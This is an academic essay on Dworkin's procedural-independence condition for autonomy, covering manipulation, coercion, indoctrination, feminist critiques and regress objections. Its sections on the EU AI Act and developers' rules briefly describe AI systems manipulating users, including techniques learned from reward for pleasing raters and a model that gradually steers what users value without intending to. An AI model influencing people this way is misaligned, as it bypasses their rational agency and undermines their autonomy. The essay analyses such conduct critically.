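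Omission alone can't violate procedural independence, then, because anyone who informs someone leaves something out. It seems to matter whether the speaker chose what to leave out because of its effect on the listener's approval, and whether he would answer truthfully if she asked. The lazy physician serves her patient badly but passes both tests. The doctor with the two figures fails the first, and also fails the second if he would still hide, when asked, that he had already made the decision.

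Teachers are a harder case. Greenspan describes one who gets beginners interested in her field by showing uncritical enthusiasm and ignoring problems that might put them off. The teacher chooses what to leave out because of its effect on what the students come to value. Greenspan suggests that manipulation may be justified when the person would endorse the process as well as the result, and many students would. Their endorsement bears on whether the teacher wrongs them, but it cannot by itself show that their love of the subject is independent, because they would be judging the process with tastes that it helped to form. The teacher provides more convincing evidence of independence by introducing the hard problems in the second year, since those who stay then know about them.

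Selective truth can also help someone follow standards she already holds. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make the decision that fits her considered judgments until her doctor words the odds in a way that makes it easier. The doctor still manipulates her, even though he helps her act on her own values.

### Threats and compliance

Coercion changes a person's options. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that it offers incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. Joseph Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but perverts the way she reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. If Raz is right, a threat will normally leave a person's standards unchanged. She does what the threatener wants because the threat has made the consequences of refusing too bad,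 and she no longer has that reason to obey once the threat ends.

Victims of coercion can still approve of some of what they do under threat. A woman who hands her purse to a mugger may be glad afterwards that she was frightened enough to do it. She understood her situation correctly and reasoned well, so this limited approval is as independent as any. The mugger still wronged her by forcing her to choose between her purse and her safety, and a theory of autonomy needs some requirement besides procedural independence to account for that.

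Frankfurt went further and held that coercion's effect on a person's autonomy is not essentially due to his subjection to someone else's will. A walker who drops his rucksack to outrun a landslide may be forced to do so just as strongly as one who drops it for a robber. Taylor disagrees because he thinks it matters whether a person directs his own action or acts at another's behest. Both views concern the act and allow that the victim's standards may remain intact.

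### Coercive persuasion and learning to like the inescapable

Captors who want sincere conviction have to do more than threaten, because nobody can adopt a belief simply to avoid a penalty. They may cut a prisoner off from friends and news, so that no one contradicts them, and keep him too tired to argue. They may make him write confession after confession, and give him rest and company only when he seems to mean what he writes. The threat gives him a motive to be convinced while he is too isolated to check what he is told. He may eventually judge his former life by the captors' standards and feel ashamed of it.

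Unlike obedience, his new approval may outlast his release. Its persistence is no evidence that it is independent, because lasting approval is what the captors were trying to produce. A harder case is a prisoner who finds a well-argued book in his cell and is convinced by it. If he could have rejected its argument without being punished, and can check it against other books once he is free, his captors' control over his reading doesn't make the conclusion theirs. If they would have deprived him of sleep for disagreeing, it is hard even for him to know what convinced him.

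Coercion can also lead to approval without any attempt at persuasion. Suppose a father threatens to throw his daughter out unless she works in the family shop, and ten years later she enjoys the work and would not leave. She may have become good at it, got to know the customers and found satisfactions she had not foreseen. In that case the threat put her in the shop, but her own experience gave her reasons to like it. Or she may have gradually stopped thinking about other lives because it made her miserable. Philosophers call preferences that people narrow to fit the available options adaptive preferences.

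Offering the daughter a real alternative would help to tell these two histories apart. If her father dropped the threat and offered to pay for her training elsewhere, the daughter with good reasons could consider the offer and still stay. The resigned daughter might become less content, or might refuse to think about the offer. The test is imperfect, because long resignation can leave a person unable to take an offer seriously. But it shows that a threat does not automatically undermine an endorsement, though it matters if it took the place of good reasons.

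### Whether the influencer must intend the effect

Taylor's account of the physicians makes intention decisive, but Greenspan allows for unconscious manipulation. She imagines someone who selectively approves of women when they take supportive roles, without noticing the pattern or wanting to notice it. A woman who works with him for years may come to approve of her own helpfulness and distrust her ambition, though nobody intended this. Greenspan also describes faculty meetings where everyone has to announce a vote before the secret ballot. The custom makes dissent harder even if no individual is orchestrating it.

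Intention matters to blame and helps explain why a lie feels like an invasion, but it is less clear that it matters to whether an endorsement is independent. If the selective colleague had praised and ignored women according to a plan, the effect on the woman's standards could have been the same. Dropping the requirement of intention altogether also creates a problem, because the honest physician's mistake and every accident of upbringing might then count as violating the condition.

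Michael Klenk takes a position between these. On his account, a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether his method reveals reasons for her to think, feel or act as he wishes. He need not aim at a bad result. The account covers the cynic who will say anything that works, and could cover the selective colleague if he is careless about why he approves of people. It exempts the physician who honestly reports what she believes about a drug. It does not cover the faculty's custom, because a custom has no wishes about how people think, feel or act. The custom could still violate Dworkin's condition, which concerns influences that make an endorsement alien and does not mention anyone's intentions.

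### What the three influences share

In their damaging forms, manipulation, deception and coercion produce an endorsement by a process that would work whether or not the person had good reason for the endorsement. The cynic's flattery, the friend's purchases and the captors' use of sleep deprivation can promote a worthless aim as easily as a good one. Honest argument is different, at least ideally, because a bad argument should fail when the listener examines it. Several recent definitions of manipulation use a similar idea. Gorin, for example, later described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

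The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts that appeal to reasons do not specify which reasons matter. The objection is especially serious for endorsement. If the relevant reasons are those a person recognises, a manipulator who changes her standards also changes her reasons, and his influence will then seem legitimate to her. If they are the reasons that really exist, whether or not she recognises them, judging whether her endorsement is independent involves judging whether her aim is good, which a content-neutral theory was meant to avoid.

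Manipulation, deception and coercion are not the only influences that can undermine an endorsement's independence. Dworkin's own list in 1976 included withheld information and ended with "and so on". The list should also include the custom of announcing votes and the colleague's unnoticed favouritism. Exhaustion belongs on it too, since it can weaken a person's resistance until she approves of whatever will let her rest. But some manipulation and some threats leave an endorsement independent, so even a longer list would need an account of when each influence undermines independence.

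Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, points out that an overly demanding theory of autonomy denies authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, while an overly lax one gives authority to harmful decisions that lack the justification autonomy would provide. A hospital that treated every framed statistic as a violation could overrule nearly any patient, but one that looked only for lies and threats would accept the ninety-year-old's "refusal" as her own.

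## The objection that the condition is too vague

Dworkin's condition needs an account of when an influence undermines an endorsement, and critics object that he never gave one. Dworkin accepted that other people and outside circumstances have shaped everything a person approves of, including the standards she uses when she reflects. Procedural independence must therefore forbid some influences and permit others, and to apply it to a new case we need a principle for telling them apart. Dworkin gives us words such as "alien" and "subvert" and examples such as hypnosis. But the words only label the difference, and we could already classify the examples. The critics conclude that we cannot use the condition to decide whether an endorsement is independent unless we have already decided.

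Almost everyone accepts that other people shape what we endorse. A defender of Dworkin can deny that we need a principle for telling which influences undermine procedural independence, since people use many concepts competently without one. Or a defender can argue that such a principle exists but philosophers have not yet stated it well.

### Borderline cases and missing principles

The serious charge of vagueness is that we do not know what distinguishes influences that undermine procedural independence from those that don't. We do know what distinguishes dusk from night. The difference is a matter of light, so it does no harm that nobody can name the minute at which one becomes the other. Procedural independence will also have borderline cases. A doctor may word the odds of an operation in a slightly leading way, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the wording was leading enough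 to spoil the patient's approval. If the condition were vague only in this way, it would be no worse off than most concepts in ethics.

Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, offers two cases that help to separate the two complaints. Julie and Meredith are young women, each in a new relationship with a much older man. Each man says one morning that he would find his partner more attractive if she had larger breasts. After thinking it over, Julie leaves her partner and Meredith decides to have implants. Most people will regard Julie's decision as autonomous and have some doubts about Meredith's. Killmister deliberately gives few details, because a good theory should let us work out what else we need to find out about Meredith, even if the answers leave us unsure.

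Dworkin's condition partly passes this test. His examples lead us to ask whether the man lied to Meredith about the surgery, hid its risks from her, or wore down her resistance. But suppose he did none of these things, and she approves of having implants because she grew up believing that a woman's worth depends on her looks. The examples don't suggest anything further to ask about her. To apply to this case, the condition needs a principle that covers upbringing.

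### Upbringing, religious schooling and advertising

Parents begin to shape a child before she can reason, so they cannot do it by engaging her reason. Dworkin's faculties test, which separates influences that subvert critical reflection from those that promote it, still gives sensible results. Parents who teach a child to check a story before she repeats it promote reflection, because the habit will make her a better judge of her own aims. Under the test, a father can also bring up his daughter to love fishing, since he changes what she will approve of without weakening her ability to question it. The test is even more useful when parents teach something about reflection itself. If a girl learns that it is shameful to doubt her elders, the test counts that influence as subversive because she will reflect less, even though she may be proud of it.

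The faculties test is hard to apply to some kinds of religious education. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a child who can never shake off her belief in God after her parents tell her in graphic detail about the hell that awaits anyone who questions his existence. Killmister agrees with him that this upbringing inhibits her autonomy. At the other extreme, a school might teach the same faith and spend the final year on the best objections to it. A village school might fall between these cases if its teachers are kind and answer every question honestly, but everyone in the village believes the same things and no pupil ever meets a serious objection. To judge how well its pupils reflect, the test needs a standard of good reflection. The teachers may think a pupil reflects well when she asks how a doctrine applies to her own life, while a sceptic thinks she must ask whether it is true. A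 content-neutral theory has difficulty choosing a standard without siding with one of them.

Advertising raises a different difficulty. A man sees the same expensive watch in hundreds of adverts, always on the wrist of someone rich and relaxed. He comes to want the watch and to approve of wanting it, as a sign of ambition. He knew they were adverts, and none made a false claim. Asking how many adverts it takes to spoil his endorsement is like asking exactly when dusk begins, but why repetition should matter at all is a question of principle. One answer is that repetition would have worked just as well for a worthless watch. By that standard, though, much of an ordinary childhood also looks suspect, since children everywhere come to prefer the food, songs and manners they grew up with, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

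### The contented wife and oppressive socialisation

The case that has caused the most trouble is a wife who is content to be subservient. In the version Killmister takes from the philosopher Andrea Westlund, the Deferential Wife does what her husband wants because he wants it, and when pressed for reasons, she can offer only his. We can add that nobody hypnotised her, lied to her or kept books from her. Her mother and aunts lived the same way, and she is glad to live as they did.

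Feminist philosophers have used such cases to argue that people shaped by oppressive socialisation will pass any purely procedural test. Such socialisation can leave a woman's reasoning intact while supplying the standards she reflects with. The more thoroughly it works, the more easily she passes, because she will approve of her desires and may also approve of the upbringing that gave them to her. Paul Benson made this argument in 1991 about norms of feminine beauty, and the worry about Meredith is the same.

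Natalie Stoljar uses "feminist intuition" for the judgment that people who have undergone oppressive socialisation are not autonomous. She argues that no content-neutral theory can explain this judgment, and that a theory of autonomy should instead restrict what people can autonomously prefer. In one of her examples, women took risks with contraception partly because they accepted the norm that pregnancy and motherhood would make them worthier. Stoljar thinks this norm is false and open to criticism, and that a decision based on it is not autonomous. She does not condemn the decision itself, since another woman could take the same risk for other reasons.

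Killmister defends the procedural side against part of this argument. A woman who has absorbed only some patriarchal norms can use the rest of her values to assess them. If she finds that the norms fit those values, it is plausible that they have become hers. If indoctrination instead produced every value she has, a critic who still insists that they are not hers seems to assume that she has a truer self untouched by society, an idea most of the feminist critics reject. Killmister thinks it is better to accept that these values now make up who she is, while leaving room to say that she lacks autonomy for some other reason.

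The reply succeeds against the demand for a self untouched by social influence, but a critic can object without making that demand. She can say that the wife might have had other standards, equally social in origin, that would have left her more able to question her position. The critic would still need to explain what that ability is.

Self-trust supplies some of that account. Killmister draws on Benson's discussion of gaslighting, in which someone tries to make a person doubt her perception of reality. A woman who believes she is delusional may have all the information she needs and still be unable to use it. An upbringing that teaches girls that women are irrational can have a similar effect. We can therefore distinguish a wife who trusts her judgment and chooses to defer from one who defers because she learned that her judgment isn't worth trusting. Dworkin's faculties test would count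 the second wife's upbringing as subversive without requiring a verdict on whether wives should defer. The test is less clear about the first wife, and perhaps it should let her endorsement stand.

### Killmister's survey of failed answers

Killmister requires a theory both to classify cases plausibly and to explain how harmful socialisation damages autonomy. She finds that several leading theories fail to meet one of these requirements.

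John Christman's test is whether a person would feel alienated from her desire if she knew how she had acquired it. Killmister thinks this test is promising but insufficient. Christman also rules out factors that inhibit self-reflection, such as uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and lack of a minimal education. He adds manipulation but doesn't explain what counts as manipulative, so it is unclear from his theory what we should find out about Meredith. Mele counts a value as compelled, roughly, when others instil it by bypassing a person's capacities for self-control and she cannot get rid of it. Killmister objects that this counts against Julie. Her parents gave her a respect for reasons and evidence before she could reason, and she cannot shed it, just as a parent cannot stop loving a child. When she uses it to approve of her other values, her approval therefore rests on a compelled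 value.

Stoljar gives the expected verdicts on both women but, in Killmister's view, fails to explain them, because she never identifies the part of autonomy that a false or oppressive belief damages. Westlund explains them by holding that a person governs herself only if she is ready to answer for her choices when others challenge them, which the Deferential Wife is not. But this requirement also counts against a woman who can defend her submission only by citing the Bible. Killmister points out that people often have nothing further to offer in defense of their basic convictions. If Julie's refusal rests on an unshakeable belief that women should not mutilate their bodies, Westlund would have to deny that she is autonomous, and a deeper conviction would count further against her.

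In later work, Benson required only that a person claim authority for what she does, without having to justify it. Killmister replies with a story from Albert Moll's book on hypnotism. Moll told a hypnotised man to take a flowerpot from the window when he woke, wrap it in a cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, then explained that the plant had looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. Killmister allows that the anecdote may not be wholly reliable, but people are good at inventing reasons for what they did. Benson meets such cases by excluding mind control and serious lack of information. He then has to explain what counts as mind control, and that explanation has nothing to do with claiming authority.

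Like Dworkin, Christman and Benson thus offer a good central idea and an unexplained list of exclusions. This is evidence that the principle behind the exclusions is hard to find, but a few failures cannot show that it does not exist. Moreover, Mele's theory excludes too much and Benson's too little, which suggests that there is something for a theory to get right.

### Pereboom's four cases

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that the search is hopeless if earlier events determine everything we do. His argument, developed in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), concerns moral responsibility. He describes four versions of a murder in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every version, Plum wants to act on the desire that moves him, the killing is in character, and he would have responded to different reasons in other circumstances.

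In the first version, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to produce Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to weigh reasons selfishly and have not interfered since. In the third, his household and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, Plum had an ordinary upbringing, and his choice follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth version either.

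The same series of cases can be applied to endorsement. A device might produce the lawyer's approval of sculpture at every moment. Surgeons might have set her up in infancy to approve of artistic lives, or a strict community of artists might have trained her to. Or she might have grown up with parents who took her to galleries. If the device deprives her of procedural independence, and no difference between one case and the next restores it, then ordinary upbringing deprives her of it too. This matches the position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Pereboom, that mind control only draws our attention to what is true whenever causes beyond our control determine our motives.

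Pereboom's argument has three large steps, whereas the puzzle about dusk depends on many tiny ones. He challenges his opponents to identify a difference that matters at any of the three. The obvious answer is that other people control Plum in the earlier cases and nobody controls him in the last. Pereboom replies that the verdict would be the same if the device had formed by chance. The illness that left a cautious man reckless raised the same problem for Dworkin's responsibility test.

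Another reply starts from the ordinary case at the end of the series. Most people are confident that an ordinary man who kills for gain is responsible, so if no step in the series makes a difference to responsibility, he is also responsible when the neuroscientists control his reasoning. Michael McKenna has defended a reply of this kind. Dworkin could not comfortably accept it, because it would imply that the thorough hypnotist's victim meets his condition.

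A defender of Dworkin's condition does better to challenge the steps in Pereboom's argument. If a device renews someone's approval every second, that person has no settled standards that later experience could correct, whereas a person with a trained outlook may have them. The community case sounds bad because we imagine training that crushes doubt, but Pereboom stipulates that Plum responds to reasons to the same degree in every case. If the lawyer's community left her able to see the case for staying in law and to act on it, it is much less obvious that her approval is not her own. If it did not, the faculties test can distinguish her upbringing from an ordinary one.

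### Clear cases, degrees and practical lines

Defenders of the condition can also point to agreement about clear cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely accept that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, although the distinction behind these judgments is "extremely elusive". Doctors recognised many diseases before they understood their causes, and we can likewise call hypnosis a violation before the theory is complete. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the condition arbitrary, but it works poorly against Pereboom, who relies on our agreement about the clear case and extends it step by step to the ordinary one. It also doesn't help with the contented wife, about whom people disagree.

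Killmister recommends asking how autonomous a person is in a particular decision, rather than whether she is autonomous. Killmister measures this by degree along five dimensions: knowledge of the world, knowledge of oneself, authentic motives, an intention that reflects those motives, and success in carrying out the intention. Of these, authentic motives are closest to procedural independence. A motive is authentic to the extent that the person endorses keeping it, and would still endorse it if she knew its history and the relevant facts about the world. For Meredith, these facts would include the history of patriarchy and its usual effects on women who grow up under it.

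This is the principle we need for the vagueness to be harmless, because we now know what to look for. Cult members who obey their leader because they believe she is a god act less autonomously in their dealings with her, since they are mistaken about what they are doing. A school that teaches only intelligent design reduces the autonomy of pupils who are committed to understanding nature, but perhaps not of those who lack that commitment. The same socialisation can therefore reduce one person's autonomy but not another's, which seems right.

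It is unclear how far full knowledge would help against the thorough hypnotist. Killmister says that a victim who was also hypnotised into liking hypnosis would at least have access to reasons to distrust that feeling, once she knew the hypnotist's motives and how people have used hypnosis before. But if he also planted her view of which reasons count, she could learn all this and remain unmoved. Even if autonomy comes in degrees, people must still make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to honour a patient's refusal. Killmister suggests that different uses of autonomy call for different levels of it, so we might require less before respecting a choice of clothes than a refusal of a blood transfusion.

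Dworkin replies that the distinction between hypnosis and rational inquiry is practical, not metaphysical. It concerns how we have reason to treat people. If someone came to her view by argument, we can argue with her about it and expect her to defend it. If a hypnotist gave it to her, we should deal with the hypnotist instead. Practical lines can be legitimate even when the cases on either side do not differ deeply, as when the law makes people adults on a birthday although they hardly change overnight.

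This is a strong reply to the argument from determinism, since Pereboom's ordinary Plum can give and hear reasons whether or not earlier events fixed his choice. But an age of majority makes sense only because young people gain judgment as they grow up. A practical line between kinds of influence must likewise follow some real difference, and Dworkin left that difference to later work. It is also not enough that people must treat their own decisions as up to them when they deliberate, as some followers of Kant emphasise, because the hypnotist's victim does the same.

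### The European Union's ban

Legislators have had to draw such a line before philosophers agreed on one. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act (*Chapter II*) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. It remained in force after the EU amended the Act in 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms, and offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

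A technique of the listed kinds is not enough by itself. It must also aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Changing someone's decision does not by itself make an influence improper, since good advice does that too. The test relies mainly on the impairment of informed decision-making to identify improper influence, much as Dworkin relies on the subversion of critical faculties.

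The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain these terms. Subliminal techniques work below or above the threshold of awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities, and they count even if the person notices them but cannot resist. The Commission contrasts these techniques with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate it, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

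Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional. The Commission holds that the ban can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate anyone, because a system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from rewards for pleasing human raters. False statements that a chatbot makes by accident may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users and taken suitable precautions.

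Some of the Commission's definitions are circular, as critics of procedural independence would predict. It defines manipulative techniques as ones that influence behaviour in a way that undermines individual autonomy, which is the notion that needs explaining. Much of the practical guidance comes from examples, from the standard of an average member of the targeted group, and from instructions to assess each case on its facts. Lawyers are used to working like this, so the ban offers some support for Dworkin's view that people can draw a practical line before they have a theory. This support is weaker than it looks, because the requirement of significant harm settles many difficult cases before anyone has to decide whether the influence was improper.

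The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. It says the ban does not cover this chatbot because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. If a smoker asked for this treatment, the chatbot serves an aim he already endorsed. If he had no wish to quit, and the chatbot led him to want to quit and to approve of wanting it, his endorsement is as dependent as the one the hypnotist planted in the lawyer. Dworkin's condition makes no exception for planted endorsements that are good for people. The ban also concerns behaviour and decisions, so it would be hard to apply to a system that changed only how someone judged her own life, until she acted.

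### Developers' rules for their own models

The constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions or interests only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also offers the rule of thumb that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

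In the 2025 editions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI draws the line elsewhere. It says its models must not pursue their own agenda by steering users, and it lists psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selective emphasis or omission as examples of steering.

Neither company's rule requires significant harm, so both would cover the subliminal chatbot that the Commission permits. OpenAI's rule also covers the selective use of true statements. But a rule against agendas helps least when there is no agenda, as with the colleague who praised women for supportive work without noticing he was doing it. A model that habitually responded more warmly to some ambitions than to others could likewise change what a user approves of without trying to.

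Anthropic's rule of thumb about disclosure is better at catching hidden motives than gradual influence. Nobody may mind disclosing any one of a hundred encouraging replies, or any one advert for the watch. Disclosure protects a person by giving her the chance to object, but she will object only if she still has standards by which the influence looks wrong.

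## The objection that the condition is circular or leads to a regress

A person can object to an influence only by using standards she already has, and some influences also supply those standards. For example, a nineteen-year-old nursing student, lonely in a new city, accepts an invitation to supper from members of a small sect. Two years later she has left her course to work on the sect's farm. The sect has taught her both that its founder speaks for God and how to examine that belief. When she has a doubt, she asks herself whether it makes her feel proud or humble. Doubting a prophet always feels a little proud, so she puts the doubt aside and believes she has thought it through. She wants to stay on the farm and approves of that desire.

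Dworkin's condition ought to explain what is wrong with the convert's approval, but four arguments suggest that it can't. Critics often treat them as one argument because they all start from the fact that her standards have their own history, although they need different replies.

### The regress

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised the regress against Frankfurt, who held that a desire is a person's own when she has a second-order volition in its favour. But a second-order volition is only another desire, and she may care as little about it as Frankfurt's wanton cares about his cravings. If a third-order volition has to give it authority, a fourth must do the same for the third. Dworkin's demand that an endorsement have a sound origin seems to start a similar series:

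1. A desire is a person's own only if she endorses it and her endorsement is procedurally independent.
2. Her endorsement is procedurally independent only if she has examined how she came to it and approved.
3. This further approval must be procedurally independent too.
4. So every approval requires another one, without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of approvals.
6. Therefore nobody's desires are her own.

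The convert's case makes the second step tempting. Suppose she reviews her conversion and is pleased with it. We would want to know what standard she used, and it was the pride test.

Frankfurt accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit but thought a person could end it with a "decisive commitment" to one of her first-order desires. Watson answered that ending it is arbitrary unless she has a reason to stop there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt later explained that a commitment is decisive when she makes it without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. Stopping then is no more arbitrary than ending a search for your keys once you have found them. But the convert has no reservations because the pride test removes each one as it appears, so there may still be questions to ask about the founder after she has stopped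 asking.

In a still later version, Frankfurt required only that a person be satisfied with her higher-order desire. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) calls this the most influential account of what makes a desire a person's own, and explains that being satisfied means having no aversion to the higher-order desire at any higher level. The series ends because the absence of an aversion is not a further attitude that needs support. But the convert has no such aversion either. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, avoids the regress by requiring a disposition to endorse instead of an actual endorsement. A person can be disposed to approve at every level without performing endless acts of approval. The convert can have this disposition too, since she would get the same answer from the pride test each time.

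These replies stop the regress by weakening the demand on the person's present state of mind, so they don't help with manipulation. Dworkin has a better reply because his second requirement concerns the process that led to her approval. *Disputing Autonomy* treats structural theories like Frankfurt's and procedural theories like Dworkin's as different responses to the regress. On a procedural theory, independence can be a negative condition. Certain influences must not have produced her endorsement, but she doesn't need to have confirmed that they didn't.

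The argument is therefore wrong to claim that an endorsement is independent only if the person has checked it. The convert's approval fails Dworkin's condition because of what the sect did to her reflection, and we can describe this without asking whether she approves of it. If nothing like this happened to another woman, her endorsement is independent even if she has never thought about where it came from.

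A weaker regress remains for anyone who wants to find out whether her own endorsements are independent. She has to use her own judgment, which the influence may have damaged. But she doesn't have to doubt all of it at once. The convert could try the pride test on a rival sect whose prophet she thinks is a fraud, and would find that it protects him equally well. This might not persuade her, but a person can discover a fault in her standards this way without first having a complete set of approved standards.

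The negative reading answers the regress if we can say which influences are forbidden without requiring the person's approval of them. But it does not explain how she first acquired standards of her own.

### The starting-point problem

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the next difficulty the "Ab Initio Problem", from the Latin for "from the beginning". It applies even if a person's history of endorsements is finite:

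1. A person makes a desire her own by endorsing it with standards that are already her own.
2. Her standards are her own only if she endorsed them or otherwise governed how she acquired them.
3. Her first standards came from her parents, temperament and surroundings before she could govern anything.
4. So her first standards were not her own, and endorsing a desire with them did not make it her own.
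5. All her later endorsements depend on the first ones.
6. Therefore none of her desires is her own.

Here the series ends in something the person did not govern, whereas in the regress it never ends. Reading independence negatively, as the absence of improper influence, doesn't solve this problem, because a woman may have had no say in her cautious temperament even if no improper influence produced it.

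Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, combines the two problems in a trilemma. If every endorsement needs another, the series never ends. If the series ends in something the person never governed, her autonomy seems to come from a source that lacks it. If something other than endorsement gives her first standards their authority, the theory is incomplete until it identifies that source. Weimer identifies it as the person's reflective capacities. He holds that they can confer autonomy without having received it from anything else, because they are part of what she is as a rationally reflective being. He calls such a source an "unmoved mover" of autonomy.

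No theory could meet the demand that a person choose her own starting point. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, points out that a choice must draw on some motive the chooser already has, or be an unintelligible spasm. Since nobody has made infinitely many choices, everyone's earliest motives are unchosen. Someone who insists on governing her first standards is asking to judge them with nothing to judge them by.

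The argument assumes that a desire can become a person's own only through something that is already her own, just as a buyer can get title to land only from someone who has it. Self-government is more like swimming, which every swimmer learned by making movements that were not yet swimming. Similarly, a child can begin with the standards her parents gave her, notice that her mother's rule about honesty conflicts with her father's about politeness, and change one of them. After many such revisions, her outlook depends on her own judgments as well as theirs. This reply defeats the conclusion that nobody's desires are her own.

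It is less clear what the reply implies about the convert, who had an ordinary childhood and a mind of her own before she met the sect. Weimer discusses an account by Robert Noggle on which manipulation is compatible with autonomy if it creates a person's first coherent and stable self, but not if it implants attitudes in a self that already exists. On this account, the sect undermined the convert's autonomy. But if she later has a daughter on the farm, and the sect teaches the girl the same belief and the same pride test, the account implies that the daughter's faith can be fully autonomous.

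The philosopher Mikhail Valdman finds it implausible that anything important could depend on which set of desires came first. He seems right about the mother and daughter, since the pride test stops both from finding fault with the founder. Weimer also thinks the order is irrelevant, and asks whether the person has applied adequate reflective capacities to her attitudes, which neither woman has done. The mother may have better prospects of doing so, because she learned on her nursing course to check claims against evidence, even if she no longer does this with the founder's.

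If reflective capacities are the source of autonomy, it can't matter how a person got them. Weimer must therefore accept that if a scientist implanted good capacities in someone against her will, her later decisions could still be autonomous. The scientist would have wronged her, but it would be odd to deny that she could reason for herself. In a 2009 book, Taylor holds that a person's decisions are autonomous to the extent that she is satisfied with how she makes them, meaning that she believes she has sufficient reason to keep deciding that way. Weimer replies that a person would not be autonomous if a scientist implanted in her both an irrational way of making decisions and the belief that there is good reason to keep using it. The sect has done much the same to the convert without surgery. Her satisfaction with the pride test can't give her endorsements authority, because the sect produced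 that satisfaction too.

### Circular definition

Replies to the regress and the starting-point problem assume that we can recognise a bad influence or a damaged capacity. According to the circularity charge, Dworkin's formula gives no help with this, because it uses the notion of autonomy to explain autonomy:

1. A person is autonomous only if no influence has made her endorsements alien to her.
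2. An endorsement is alien to her if it is not her own.
3. An endorsement is her own only if she came to it autonomously.
4. Therefore a person is autonomous only if she came to her endorsements autonomously.

The conclusion is true but useless, because the sect's founder could accept it and still say that the convert came to her faith autonomously. Replacing "alien" with a list of forbidden influences doesn't help if the list includes manipulation and we then define manipulation, as the European Commission does, partly as influence that undermines autonomy. The circularity charge differs from the objection that Dworkin gave no principle for separating good influences from bad ones. A critic can grant that he gave one and still object that we must already know who is autonomous before we can apply it.

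One reply is to define the influences without mentioning autonomy. This is easy for deception, which is usually defined only in terms of beliefs and intentions. It also seems possible for indoctrination. According to *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights*, the philosopher of education Paul Hirst thought that indoctrination at least limits people's consideration of what fundamentally justifies their beliefs. The pride test does this to the convert by turning her attention from whether the founder speaks for God to how she feels when she asks that question. We can establish this by watching how she deals with doubts, before we decide whether she is autonomous.

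A critic can then ask why indoctrination and deception belong on the same list. Thalberg (1978), in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action*, asked what distinguishes desires that come from conditioning, brainwashing or hypnosis from harmless ones. According to Weimer, Sarah Buss complains, much as Killmister does, that theories based on deliberation typically just list such influences. If the listed influences have nothing in common except that they undermine autonomy, the condition is circular again.

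Buss's own account avoids the circle because it defines disabling traits without appealing to autonomy. She counts a trait as disabling if, as a stable disposition, it typically prevents human beings from satisfying a basic need without exceptional effort. But the convert eats well, sleeps well and has friends on the farm, and her reliance on the pride test may not prevent her from meeting any basic need. If it doesn't, Buss's definition misses an influence that a theory of procedural independence should catch.

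Dworkin's idea of subverting critical reflection is more promising because we can describe what the subversion does. The pride test makes the convert's verdict the same whatever she learns about the founder. If a former member showed her letters in which the founder admitted to inventing his visions, she would feel humble for doubting the letters and proud for suspecting him. Someone who reflects well may also keep her faith, but her verdict could change if the evidence did. This description relies on evidence or reasons, and philosophers disagree about which reasons count. That is a difficulty, but it does not make the definition circular.

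Another reply is that the condition is circular, but that a wide circle can be informative. In chess, the king is the piece that a player must not leave in check, and check is an attack on the king. A beginner can still learn what both words mean because she also learns how the pieces move. Similarly, we might explain autonomy by independence, independence by undamaged critical reflection, and critical reflection by the ability to govern one's own judgments. This brings us back to self-government, but along the way we learn to look at how the convert handles the letters. Merely replacing "alien" with "not her own" would not tell us what to examine.

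The circularity charge is therefore fair against Dworkin's formula on its own, and against any account that defines manipulation only by its effect on autonomy. It fails against the condition as he developed it, because he distinguished influences that subvert reflection from those that promote it, although that distinction needs more detail than he gave it.

### Whether endorsement does any work

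Suppose we can define the forbidden influences without circularity. Another argument then concludes that endorsement has no job left in the theory:

1. An endorsement makes a desire a person's own only if it is procedurally independent.
2. An ordinary sculptor and the hypnotist's victim both endorse their desire to sculpt, so the difference between them lies in independence and not in endorsement.
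3. We can test a first-order desire directly, by asking whether hypnosis, deception or a similar influence produced it.
4. A desire that passes this test is the person's own, and a desire that fails it is not.
5. Therefore endorsement adds nothing, and a theory of autonomy can do without it.

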